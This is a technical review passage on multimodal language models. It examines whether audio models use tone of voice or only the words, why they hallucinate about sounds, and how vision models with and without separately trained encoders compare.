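High scores on such tests don't show how much a model relies on the sound rather than the words. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates the two with 7,939 multiple-choice questions about emotion. In some recordings, an actor says a neutral sentence such as "It's eleven o'clock" in an angry or sad voice. In a second group, the words and the voice express the same emotion. In a third they conflict, as in sarcasm, and a fourth has no words, only sounds such as laughs and sighs.

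The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the five models tested on the recordings. The first column of scores shows the accuracy a model would get by always choosing the most common emotion.

| Recording | Most common emotion | Qwen3-Omni-30B, sound | Gemini 2.5 Pro, sound | Gemini 2.5 Pro, sound and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 16.9 | 29.3 | 34.9 | 41.7 |
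| Words and voice agree | 26.5 | 42.4 | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| Words and voice conflict | 39.0 | 37.4 | 36.9 | 42.6 |
| Laughs, sighs and similar sounds | 32.6 | 21.0 | 15.7 | – |

All five models did worse on laughs and sighs than they would have by always giving the same answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually chose "neutral". When words and voice conflicted, the models often detected the sarcasm but labelled most of the recordings as ridicule or frustration, whatever the specific emotion was.

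Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on neutral sentences fell from 34.0 to 19.8 percent when the researchers added a transcript to the same recordings. This is the clearest sign that words can override the voice. It doesn't happen in every model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with the transcript.

The title's suggestion that the models only transcribe is too strong. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 34.9 percent on neutral sentences, while the same mix of answers given at random would have scored 12.8 percent, so the model must have used some of the information in the voice. The emotion labels are also hard to predict from words, and even where words and voice agreed, no model scored above 39 percent from the transcript alone. The models all date from 2025, and the recordings average only 3.5 seconds and leave out the rest of the conversation.

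### Five encoders with one backbone

When a model misses a speaker's tone of voice, an obvious possible cause is an encoder trained on transcripts. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Sound Go?*, tested this by attaching five encoders to the same backbone, Qwen3.5-4B. Two were versions of Whisper and three came from codecs. For each encoder, the researchers trained a new connector of about 18 million parameters and kept everything else frozen. The training data were 55,000 hours of transcribed speech, sounds paired with descriptions, and recordings labelled for emotion.

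In the table, word errors are a percentage, and lower is better. Emotion scores are F1, which combines missed and false detections, and caption scores are CIDEr. The F1 and CIDEr scores are multiplied by 100.

| Encoder | Trained on | Vectors a second | Word errors | Emotion | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Small | Transcription | 50 | 7.05 | 46.2 | 84.7 |
| Whisper-Tiny | Transcription | 50 | 8.84 | 44.4 | 68.5 |
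| EnCodec | Reconstruction | 75 | 20.80 | 39.3 | 25.9 |
| DAC-VAE | Reconstruction | 25 | 20.46 | 40.0 | 23.5 |
| WavTokenizer | Reconstruction | 40 | 33.61 | 35.6 | 32.5 |

The Whisper encoders did better even on emotion and general sounds, where one might expect codecs to have an advantage. Size doesn't explain this, because Whisper-Tiny has about as many parameters as EnCodec. The comparison shows that replacing Whisper with one of these codecs doesn't solve the problem, but it can't show that transcription is the better training task, because the encoders also differ in architecture and training data.

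Jo and colleagues then trained linear probes on the encoders' vectors for 15 tasks and compared the probes' predictions with the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The table shows seven rows of the results, in percent.

| Task | Chance | Whisper-Small, probe | Whisper-Small, answer | EnCodec, probe | EnCodec, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in fixed sentences | 16.7 | 59 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
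| Emotion in acted dialogue | 25.0 | 69 | 58 | 56 | 52 |
| Spoken digits | 10.0 | 100 | 53 | 85 | 17 |
| City sounds | 10.0 | 90 | 31 | 70 | 20 |
| Music genres | 10.0 | 84 | 15 | 66 | 11 |
| Musical instruments | 11.1 | 97 | 14 | 61 | 17 |
| Average of all 15 tasks | – | 83.3 | 38.1 | 62.4 | 28.1 |

The first row shows that Whisper retains a good deal of information about the voice. The actors all read from the same 12 sentences, so the words can't reveal the emotion, yet the probe on Whisper-Small is 59 percent accurate. On this task, only EnCodec has no gap between probe and answer, and its probe also did poorly. On musical instruments, the gap for Whisper-Small is 83 points.

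Further probes tracked the information through the connector and the backbone's layers. On tasks other than transcription, the connector usually made the probes more accurate, and most of this gain lasted to the final layer. The connector had therefore made the information easier for a linear probe to use, and the backbone had not erased it.

Distances between the vectors gave a similar result for speaker identity. Jo and colleagues divided the average distance between different speakers saying the same sentence by the average distance between different sentences from the same speaker. A ratio near zero would mean that the vectors hardly distinguished speakers. For Whisper-Small, the ratio rose from 0.84 after the encoder to 0.90 at the end of the backbone. For the DAC-VAE codec, it fell from 0.98 to 0.88 between the same points, so the two ratios ended up almost equal.

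### Retraining the answer letters

Since the final vectors contained the information, Jo and colleagues examined the step that turns them into words. The backbone computes a score for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying the final vector h with a row of output weights:

score for "A" = w_A · h

Each row has 2,560 numbers. The researchers retrained only the rows for the answer letters, a total of 10,000 to 26,000 numbers per task. Across six tasks, this raised average accuracy by 30 to 42 points, depending on the encoder. The gain reached 78 points for spoken digits with EnCodec but was close to zero for emotion in acted dialogue, where the original answers were already about as accurate as the probes.

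The models answered with a letter 98.5 percent of the time, and forbidding all other tokens changed accuracy by only 0.2 points on average, so few of their errors came from failing to give a letter. A constant preference for certain letters also explained little. For Whisper-Small on musical instruments, correcting such preferences raised accuracy from 14.7 to 16.7 percent, while retraining the rows raised it to 59.7 percent.

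The effect also appeared with a second backbone, Ministral 3 3B. With Whisper-Small, its average rose from 35.5 to 79.6 percent after retraining, close to the 80.1 percent reached by a probe on the final layer.

This agreement is not very surprising, because the retrained rows are almost a linear probe. Both multiply the final vector by one learned list of numbers per option, and both learn from labelled examples. If "A" always stands for the same instrument, as it apparently does in the main experiment, the row for "A" can learn to detect that instrument without any connection to its name. The experiment therefore confirms that the information is linearly available and that a small change can use it, but not that the model had already identified the instrument and merely failed to choose the letter.

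For digits, the option letters seem to be the main problem. When Jo and colleagues replaced them with the words for the options, Whisper-Small's accuracy rose from 74.5 to 99.0 percent without retraining. For instruments, the same change lowered accuracy from 14.7 to 12.1 percent. A missing link between an instrument's sound and its name would explain the instrument result. LLaVA-1.5 similarly failed to name dog breeds that its encoder could distinguish.

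The probes' scores aren't a reliable upper limit on the model's accuracy either. On short spoken commands, the model with WavTokenizer answered 47 percent correctly, while the probe on its encoder scored 25 percent.

Several features of the training make large gaps more likely here than in commercial models. Jo and colleagues trained the models to give a transcript, a description or an emotion, but never to choose among lettered options. They kept the backbone frozen in the main experiment, and Spark-Audio was trained on more than 200 times as many hours of audio. When they also trained the backbone with LoRA, accuracy with Whisper-Tiny rose from 8.5 to 20.5 percent on music genres and from 5.6 to 17.2 percent on instruments, while the accuracy of the final-layer probes hardly changed.

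Larger models with extensive training on audio questions may therefore have much smaller gaps. Jo and colleagues leave open whether they do, and whether similar failures occur in free-form answers. Their finding that encoders retain more information than the models' answers reflect probably applies to other small models with frozen backbones. In those models, however, the gap may be a different size, and the output weights may not be its main cause.

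### Why models understand speech less well than text

A model may answer a spoken question less accurately than the same question in writing, even when only the words matter. Cuervo and colleagues measured this on spoken versions of six tests of knowledge and reasoning. The gap in the table is the difference between the original language model's accuracy on text and the audio system's accuracy on speech.

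| System | Accuracy on speech (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper transcript given to Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7 | 5.0 |
| GLM-4-Voice-9B | 63.4 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 53.7 | 17.8 |

The first row is a cascade, in which a speech recognizer transcribes the audio and an ordinary language model answers from the transcript. The cascade is hard to beat on these tests, but it discards tone of voice and any other sounds.

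Cuervo and colleagues identify two causes. One is forgetting, in which audio training changes how the backbone responds to text. The other is misalignment, in which the same sentence leads to different predictions when spoken and when written. They measure misalignment by comparing the two sets of probabilities for the next token w:

misalignment = Σ p(w | text) log( p(w | text) / p(w | speech) )

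To test the explanation, they trained many versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. Misalignment accounted for 75 percent of the variation in accuracy on speech, and forgetting accounted for 74 percent of the variation in accuracy on text. These are correlations, but in most cases changing the training method changed both misalignment and accuracy.

Ordinary next-token training on more audiobooks and conversations worsened the misalignment between speech and text. These recordings cover a narrower range of topics than the text the language model learned from, so more speech pulled the model further towards those topics instead of teaching it to treat spoken and written sentences alike.

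The remedy, called SALAD, uses distillation. The original language model reads the transcript and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the audio model learns to produce the same probabilities from the speech, rather than learning only the single correct next word. This reduced misalignment even on topics that the recordings didn't cover.

A second stage adds a small amount of synthetic speech on topics where the two models still disagree. To choose the topics, the researchers sorted web text into 128 groups and weighted each in proportion to its misalignment to the fifth power, so a group with twice the misalignment of another got 32 times the weight. The synthetic speech amounted to 1 percent of the 142,000 hours of natural recordings. It reduced the gap from 8.0 to 4.6 points in the 3B model and from 7.9 to 6.2 points in the 7B model. On one test of science questions,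 the 3B model scored 76.7 percent with topics chosen this way and 71.9 percent with topics chosen at random.

The remedy could make the problem with tone worse. The original model receives only the transcript, so its target probabilities are the same for a sincere and a sarcastic "Great, another delay". Training an audio model to match them rewards it for responding to both the same way. None of the six tests would detect this, because their answers depend only on the words.

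### Hallucinations about sound

Language priors also affect models' answers about audio. A model asked how many times the cat meows may give a number even when the recording contains only a doorbell. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,000 questions about 3,000 clips of music, speech and other sounds, written to provoke such errors. Half of the questions contain false assumptions about the recording, like the question about the cat. The rest are about related facts and often include a false premise or an invented source.

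A response counts as hallucinated if any claim in it lacks support. Correcting the premise or admitting uncertainty is acceptable. Hallucination rates across ten models ranged from 36.1 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni to 74.8 percent, with Gemini 3.7 Flash second lowest at 36.5 percent. Every question is designed to provoke hallucination, so these rates don't estimate how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use.

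All ten models hallucinated least on speech and most on music. Every model hallucinated more than half the time on questions with false assumptions about music or other sounds. A model can easily check whether someone said a name if it represents speech much like a transcript, but to check for a violin it has to interpret the sound itself.

A model can also get a low rate by often declining to answer. On factual questions about speech and general sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni declined about three-quarters of the time. A language model graded the responses, and its judgments matched human ones 90.1 percent of the time. The grader used written descriptions of the clips instead of the audio, so it may have penalized models for mentioning real details that the descriptions left out.

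### Audio-aware decoding

Audio-aware decoding is the contrastive method described earlier for images, applied to sound. In *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding*, Hsu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) run the model once with the recording and once with silence of the same length, then combine the two sets of token scores as in the image method. If "yes" is likely even with silence, the method reduces its score, so the answer depends more on the recording.

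Hsu and colleagues tested three older models on yes-or-no questions about whether a sound is present. The F1 score for correct "no" answers rose by 0.05 to 0.43. Some of this improvement comes from answering "no" more often. When "no" is correct for half the questions, a model that ignores the recording and answers "no" to a random share r of all questions has an expected F1 of about r/(r + 0.5). Raising r from 0.18 to 0.40 increases F1 from 0.26 to 0.44, while accuracy stays at 50 percent.

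Something similar happened with Qwen2-Audio on the hardest questions, which ask about absent sounds that often accompany those in the clip. With the correction strength α set to 1, F1 rose from 0.25 to 0.44, but accuracy fell from 48.7 to 46.0 percent. When the absent sounds were chosen at random, accuracy rose from 56.8 to 76.2 percent, so on these easier questions the method helped the model use the recording.

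Soi and colleagues tested the method on eight open models, again including Qwen2-Audio. In the second run, they removed the audio instead of replacing it with silence. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained a hallucination.

| Model | Normal decoding | Audio-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36.1 | 35.9 |
| Kimi-Audio | 50.5 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 53.6 | 49.0 |
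| Covo-Audio | 61.3 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 63.6 | 54.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 64.2 | 48.9 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 71.8 | 68.5 |
| MiMo-Audio | 74.8 | 56.0 |

The rate fell in every model, by between 0.2 and 18.8 percentage points. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate changed little overall, but on questions with false assumptions about the recording, it fell from 37.2 to 25.2 percent for speech and rose from 50.6 to 64.4 percent for general sounds.

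The method also adds an instruction to focus on the audio, which may account for part of the improvement. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, that instruction alone raised one model's accuracy from 55.9 to 68.9 percent on questions with randomly chosen absent sounds. Soi and colleagues could not test the method on Gemini 3.7 Flash, because the method requires control over token scores, which Google's interface doesn't give users.

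## Models without a separately trained encoder

Most of the models described so far start from an encoder that learned from captions or unlabelled images before developers attached it to a language model. Some newer models skip this separate training, and a few have no encoder.

### What each design removes

Kimi K3 trains its vision encoder from random parameters, together with the backbone, using only the next-token loss. The encoder in the earlier *Kimi-VL Technical Report* started from SigLIP. According to study notes on the *Kimi K3* report, the developers found that an encoder started from SigLIP had larger gradients, with frequent spikes, throughout joint training. K3's encoder matched it on vision tests.

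Fuyu-8B, released by Adept AI in 2023, has no encoder. One matrix turns each patch into an image token, and the backbone does all further processing. Google's Gemma 4 12B is similar. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes frozen image and audio encoders in the rest of the family, and Google's *Gemma 4 12B: The Developer Guide* lists the image encoders at 150 or 550 million parameters. In the 12B model, according to the blog post *Gemma 4 Threw Out the Multimodal Encoders*, a module of 35 million parameters replaces the image encoder. It multiplies each patch of 48 by 48 pixels by a matrix, then adds one learned vector for the patch's column and another for its row. Grootendorst's *A Visual Guide to Gemma 4 12B* explains that this module has no attention, so patches exchange information only in the backbone.

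Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on 15 July 2026, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). As Brown and colleagues point out, Inkling also had no encoder, but its successor, Inkling 2 Small, has one with 292 million parameters. The two models may differ in many other ways, so the developer's return to an encoder doesn't show that the simpler design failed.

Meta's Chameleon (2024) turns images into discrete tokens. A separately trained image tokenizer gives each patch the code of the nearest vector in a list, much as Spark-Audio's training does for sound, except that the list is learned. The backbone looks up an embedding for this code, as it does for a word, and it can also generate images by predicting codes. Turning patches into codes loses detail. If the list has 8,192 entries, each code carries at most 13 bits, while the raw pixels of a 16-by-16 patch take up 6,144 bits. Photographs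 of a route 38 bus and a route 36 bus get different tokens only if at least one pair of corresponding patches is nearest to different entries.

Another option is to put parameters that only image tokens use inside the backbone's own layers. The table compares the five designs.

| Design | Example | Separate visual training | Parameters only for images | Image processing before the backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
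| Pretrained encoder | Qwen3-VL | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encoder trained from scratch | Kimi K3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vision-only parameters in the backbone | Test models by Brown and colleagues | No | Yes | Almost none |
| Patch embedding | Fuyu-8B, Gemma 4 12B | No | Very few | Almost none |
| Discrete image tokens | Chameleon | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A comparison at equal total compute

Brown and colleagues tested which of these properties matter by varying those in the last three columns of the table one at a time. They trained every part of each model from scratch, including the language model, using the same text and the same web images, with captions written by Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Text made up 70 percent of the training sequences.

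The researchers compared models at equal lifetime compute, which is the number of operations in all training stages together:

lifetime compute = encoder pretraining + text-only training + multimodal training

Pretraining an encoder therefore leaves less compute for the other stages. The sum excludes instruction tuning, which was the same for every model and came just before the visual tests. The visual score is the average of 16 benchmarks, four in each of four categories: general questions, knowledge, text and charts, and visual detail such as position and depth.

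### Pretrained encoders and encoders trained from scratch

With a 1.7-billion-parameter backbone, the model with an encoder trained from scratch scored 49.0, while models with pretrained encoders scored between 47.2 and 49.3, depending on the pretraining task. With a 4-billion-parameter backbone, the model with an encoder trained from scratch scored 51.2, and those with pretrained encoders scored at most 48.1. But pretraining used about 27 percent of the compute in the larger comparison, against 15 percent in the smaller one, so the models with pretrained encoders had less multimodal training.

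Builders can often download a pretrained encoder for free, so Brown and colleagues also ran a test that did not count the compute used for pretraining. They pretrained encoders contrastively for different lengths of time and gave every model the same multimodal training. The longest pretraining used more than six times as much compute as the shortest and raised the encoder's ImageNet accuracy from 80.4 to 84.4 percent, but the complete model's visual score fell from 43.2 to 41.6. A model whose encoder was trained from scratch scored 43.5.

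Most developers also start with an already trained language model. When the researchers added vision to a 1.7B model already trained on a trillion tokens of text, the encoder trained from scratch scored 48.6 and the free pretrained encoder scored 43.5. They suggest that a backbone already trained on text has difficulty reshaping contrastive features, but they didn't test this explanation.

The pretrained encoders in these experiments learned from the same images as the rest of the model. A released encoder such as SigLIP 2 has trained on much more data and might still help. Kimi K3 is some evidence that even a very large model doesn't need such an encoder, since its developers compared their own encoder with one that started from SigLIP.

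### The cost of removing the encoder

The next table gives scores for 1.7B backbones with equal lifetime compute, except for the control in the last row, which had slightly less. The control was trained only on text, then given blank images during instruction tuning and testing.

| Model | Average | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Visual detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained from scratch | 44.4 | 57.2 | 35.7 | 38.2 | 46.5 |
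| No encoder | 39.0 | 50.7 | 35.0 | 25.2 | 45.0 |
| No encoder, wider backbone | 38.6 | 48.5 | 34.2 | 29.3 | 42.2 |
| Blank images | 28.0 | 33.4 | 31.3 | 3.7 | 43.5 |

Removing the encoder lowered scores by 5.4 points on average and by 13 points on text and charts. Compared with the control, which had no pictures, the model with an encoder gained 16.4 points and the model without one gained 11.0, about two-thirds as much. On visual detail, neither model was more than 3 points above the control, so at this budget that category provides little evidence about the encoder's effect.

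The wider backbone has 0.4 billion extra parameters, the same number as the encoder, but text tokens use them too. Widening the backbone improved the text scores but not the average visual score. In a separate test, with all models trained on the same number of tokens, a wider backbone matched the encoder only when it added about twice as many parameters as the encoder did.

To estimate how much more training an encoder-free model needs, Brown and colleagues fitted formulas to models with backbones between 0.6 and 6.4 billion parameters:

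score with encoder = 13.7 + 4.40 ln N + 5.25 ln D

score without encoder = 10.8 + 4.40 ln N + 4.75 ln D

N is the size of the backbone in billions of parameters, not counting the token embeddings. D is the compute, measured in billions of text tokens that the backbone could process with it. The term with N is the same in both formulas, so it cancels when the backbones are equally large. With an encoder and D = 90, the other terms add up to 13.7 + 5.25 × 4.50 = 37.3. Without an encoder, reaching the same value requires ln D = (37.3 − 10.8)/4.75 = 5.58, so D is about 265, or about three times as much compute.

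The factor of three is an average over runs that vary considerably. In the main experiment with the 4B backbone, the encoder's lead shrank from 6.8 to 2.8 points as training went on, but in the runs used to derive the formulas, it grew from 4.3 to 7.0 points with a 3.2B backbone.

Some other studies are more favourable to encoder-free models. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) cites the developers of Tuna-2, who report that their version with an encoder learned faster early on but fell behind the encoder-free version at scale. That comparison changed all three properties at once and used a pretrained encoder, so it doesn't contradict the finding that parameters reserved for images are useful.

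A more elaborate patch embedding helped only with larger pictures. Brown and colleagues tried a four-layer network inspired by Inkling's. On pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, it scored 35.9, lower than the single matrix's score. When it compressed pictures of 640 by 640 pixels into the same number of tokens, it matched a model with an encoder, but that encoder received only 224 by 224 pixels, about an eighth as many.

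### Vision-only parameters in the backbone

An encoder reserves parameters for images and also processes the image before it meets the text. To separate these two properties, Brown and colleagues moved the encoder's 0.4 billion parameters into the backbone. In the layers that receive them, each attention matrix W gets a vision-only counterpart ΔW, and the small network F gets a counterpart ΔF:

output of an attention matrix = Wz + m ΔWz

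h ← h + F(norm(h)) + m ΔF(norm(h))

z is the input to the matrix, h is the token's vector, and "norm" is the usual normalization. The switch m is 1 for an image token and 0 for a text token, so the query for a patch of the bus photograph is (W + ΔW)z and the query for the word "bus" is Wz. Image tokens still use all the shared parameters, and text and image tokens attend to each other as usual. ΔW and the last matrix in ΔF start at zero, so at first neither ΔW nor ΔF affects the model's output.

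A simpler version adds only ΔF. In a backbone of width 2,048, a vision-only network with 8,192 hidden units has three matrices of 2,048 × 8,192 parameters, or 50 million in total. Eight such networks have 403 million parameters, about as many as the encoder. The researchers used this version to test different positions in the 28-layer backbone.

| Position of the added networks | Tokens that use them | Average visual score | Text and charts |
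|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1–8 | Image | 45.0 | 36.0 |
| All 28 layers, with narrower networks | Image | 39.4 | 31.3 |
| Eight layers spread through the backbone | Image | 37.6 | 28.1 |
| Layers 21–28 | Image | 35.1 | 23.3 |
| Layers 1–8 | Image and text | 42.3 | 30.8 |

Only the first row matches the encoder's 44.4. The last row shows that both the position of the parameters and reserving them for images matter. However, the networks in that row also process text, so their compute budget covers fewer training tokens. With twice the training, the version reserved for images still led, by 46.7 to 45.4.

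Brown and colleagues suggest that image tokens benefit most from their own processing while they are still close to raw pixels. Another reason to process them early is that text positions receive information from image tokens only through attention. Whatever ΔF adds to an image token in layer 28 can't affect the answer, because no attention layer follows, and an addition in layer 21 has only seven layers left to reach the text. In LLaVA models, much of the information about objects had already moved to the question's positions by the middle layers.

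After long training, the full version, with both ΔW and ΔF, was about as accurate as a model with an encoder. With a 4B backbone, it was more than 2 points behind at the two shortest training budgets (45.5 against 47.8, then 49.0 against 51.2) and within 0.2 points at the two longest. It also starts answering sooner, because no encoder has to finish before the backbone can begin.

The largest backbone in these experiments had 6.4 billion parameters, and no backbone used the mixture-of-experts design of Kimi K3, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. The image data were pictures with English captions, and the pictures were 224 by 224 pixels during the main training stage. Larger pictures or data with more printed text could change the size of the encoder's advantage, especially on documents.

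### Why an earlier study found no advantage

*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained from scratch with and without an encoder. The encoder-free models did better at small sizes, and the two designs performed similarly at larger ones. The encoder-free models also trained faster and used less memory.

One of the two main explanations Brown and colleagues offer is that the encoder learned too slowly. Shukor and colleagues tried encoder learning rates of a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the backbone's and kept the best, but never tried the full rate. The table shows how a lower rate affected a 1-billion-parameter model that Brown and colleagues trained.

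| Model | Encoder's learning rate | Loss on new captions | Average visual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With encoder | Same as backbone | 1.096 | 36.3 |
| With encoder | One tenth | 1.211 | 32.8 |
| With encoder | One hundredth | 1.230 | 31.2 |
| No encoder | – | 1.243 | 31.0 |

The other explanation is that the average loss may hide the benefit of an encoder. Shukor and colleagues averaged the loss over captions, plain text and web pages with pictures. Plain text has no images, and the loss on web pages barely differed between the designs. If only the caption loss improves, by 0.15 for example, the average improves by 0.05. In one comparison by Brown and colleagues, models with and without an encoder reached the same average loss, but the one with the encoder scored 4.8 points higher on visual questions.

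The researchers also reproduced the earlier result. With the low learning rate and the original web descriptions instead of rewritten captions, the encoder-free models had the lower caption loss. This makes the explanation credible, although the researchers used their own data and backbones and did not rerun the original models at a higher learning rate.

### How much encoder-free models learn from the image

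A model can reduce its loss by predicting text better without using the image. Ge and colleagues separated the two effects by computing the loss on the same text with three versions of each image: the real one, one with its patches shuffled, and a plain grey one. From these they calculated

total information from the image = loss(grey) − loss(real)

information from the layout = loss(shuffled) − loss(real)

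Shuffling preserves colours, textures and the shapes of individual characters but destroys their order, so reading a word depends on layout.

One encoder-free model had 323 million parameters and was trained on 40 billion tokens. Its loss on documents fell from 2.35 to 1.52 during training, but replacing the image with a grey one never raised the loss by more than 0.11, so the model had mostly learned to predict the documents' text without using the image. When the same model was given a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, a grey image raised the loss by 0.82, of which 0.70 came from layout. The image raised accuracy on digits in answers about documents from 62 to 90 percent with the encoder, but by only 2 to 3 points without it.

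Larger encoder-free models do learn to use layout. On the same documents, layout contributed 0.53 to 0.76 in public models (Gemma 4 12B and the NEO and Mono-InternVL families), compared with 0.65 to 0.82 in recent models with encoders. In experiments by Ge and colleagues, which went up to about a billion parameters, larger models didn't use layout more on documents. The researchers suggest the public models benefited from a pretrained language model, more image data or training in stages.

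One of their results seems to conflict with the finding that encoders don't need pretraining. They started an encoder with SigLIP 2's architecture from random parameters and trained it with the rest of the model for 8 billion tokens. This encoder did no better than a single matrix, so at that stage the benefit came from SigLIP 2's pretraining. Brown and colleagues' shortest run with a 1.7B backbone used as much compute as training on 56 billion tokens of text, and by then an encoder trained from scratch was already 5.3 points ahead of the encoder-free model. The randomly initialized encoder may have needed more training, but the studies also used different data and model sizes.

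### Which errors these designs could remove

Contrastive pretraining does little to make an encoder keep details that captions don't mention. If the encoder trains with the backbone from the start, training on a question about small print can change the encoder's parameters directly, and the connector doesn't have to translate features that were fixed in advance. Builders can get part of this benefit by continuing to train a pretrained encoder. In the comparison by Brown and colleagues, an encoder with contrastive pretraining scored 47.5 when its training continued and 45.5 when it was frozen.

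Removing the encoder avoids any loss of detail there, but the patch embedding can lose detail too. A patch in Gemma 4 12B contains 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 numbers. With 35 million parameters, a matrix that takes 6,912 inputs can have at most about 5,000 outputs, so it can't preserve every possible patch. The loss may be small in practice because neighbouring pixels in real pictures are usually similar.

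Encoder-free models still have a boundary between processing an image and producing an answer. Harwath and colleagues found that these models didn't need any exchange between modalities in their early layers, which suggests that those layers work much like an encoder. A detail in the image can still get lost there, or reach the later layers without affecting the answer. Finding the fault may be harder because there is no separate encoder to test or replace.

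None of these designs removes the language prior. All learn from the next-token loss, which rewards a correct guess from the text as much as a correct reading of the picture. Better visual features would give a model stronger evidence that a chicken has three legs, but the language prior would still bias it toward two. Brown and colleagues did not include a dedicated hallucination test such as POPE, so their scores don't show whether any of the designs reduces hallucination.

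Scarce data could be a bigger problem without a pretrained encoder. An encoder trained from scratch learns about rare birds or dog breeds only from the images in the model's training data, while a released encoder may have been trained on many more. Longer pretraining improved accuracy on ImageNet, which includes more than a hundred dog breeds. The 16 visual benchmarks mostly test other skills, so their scores might not reflect a loss of this knowledge. If the training data never pair images of a breed with its name, a model of either design has to learn the name from text alone.
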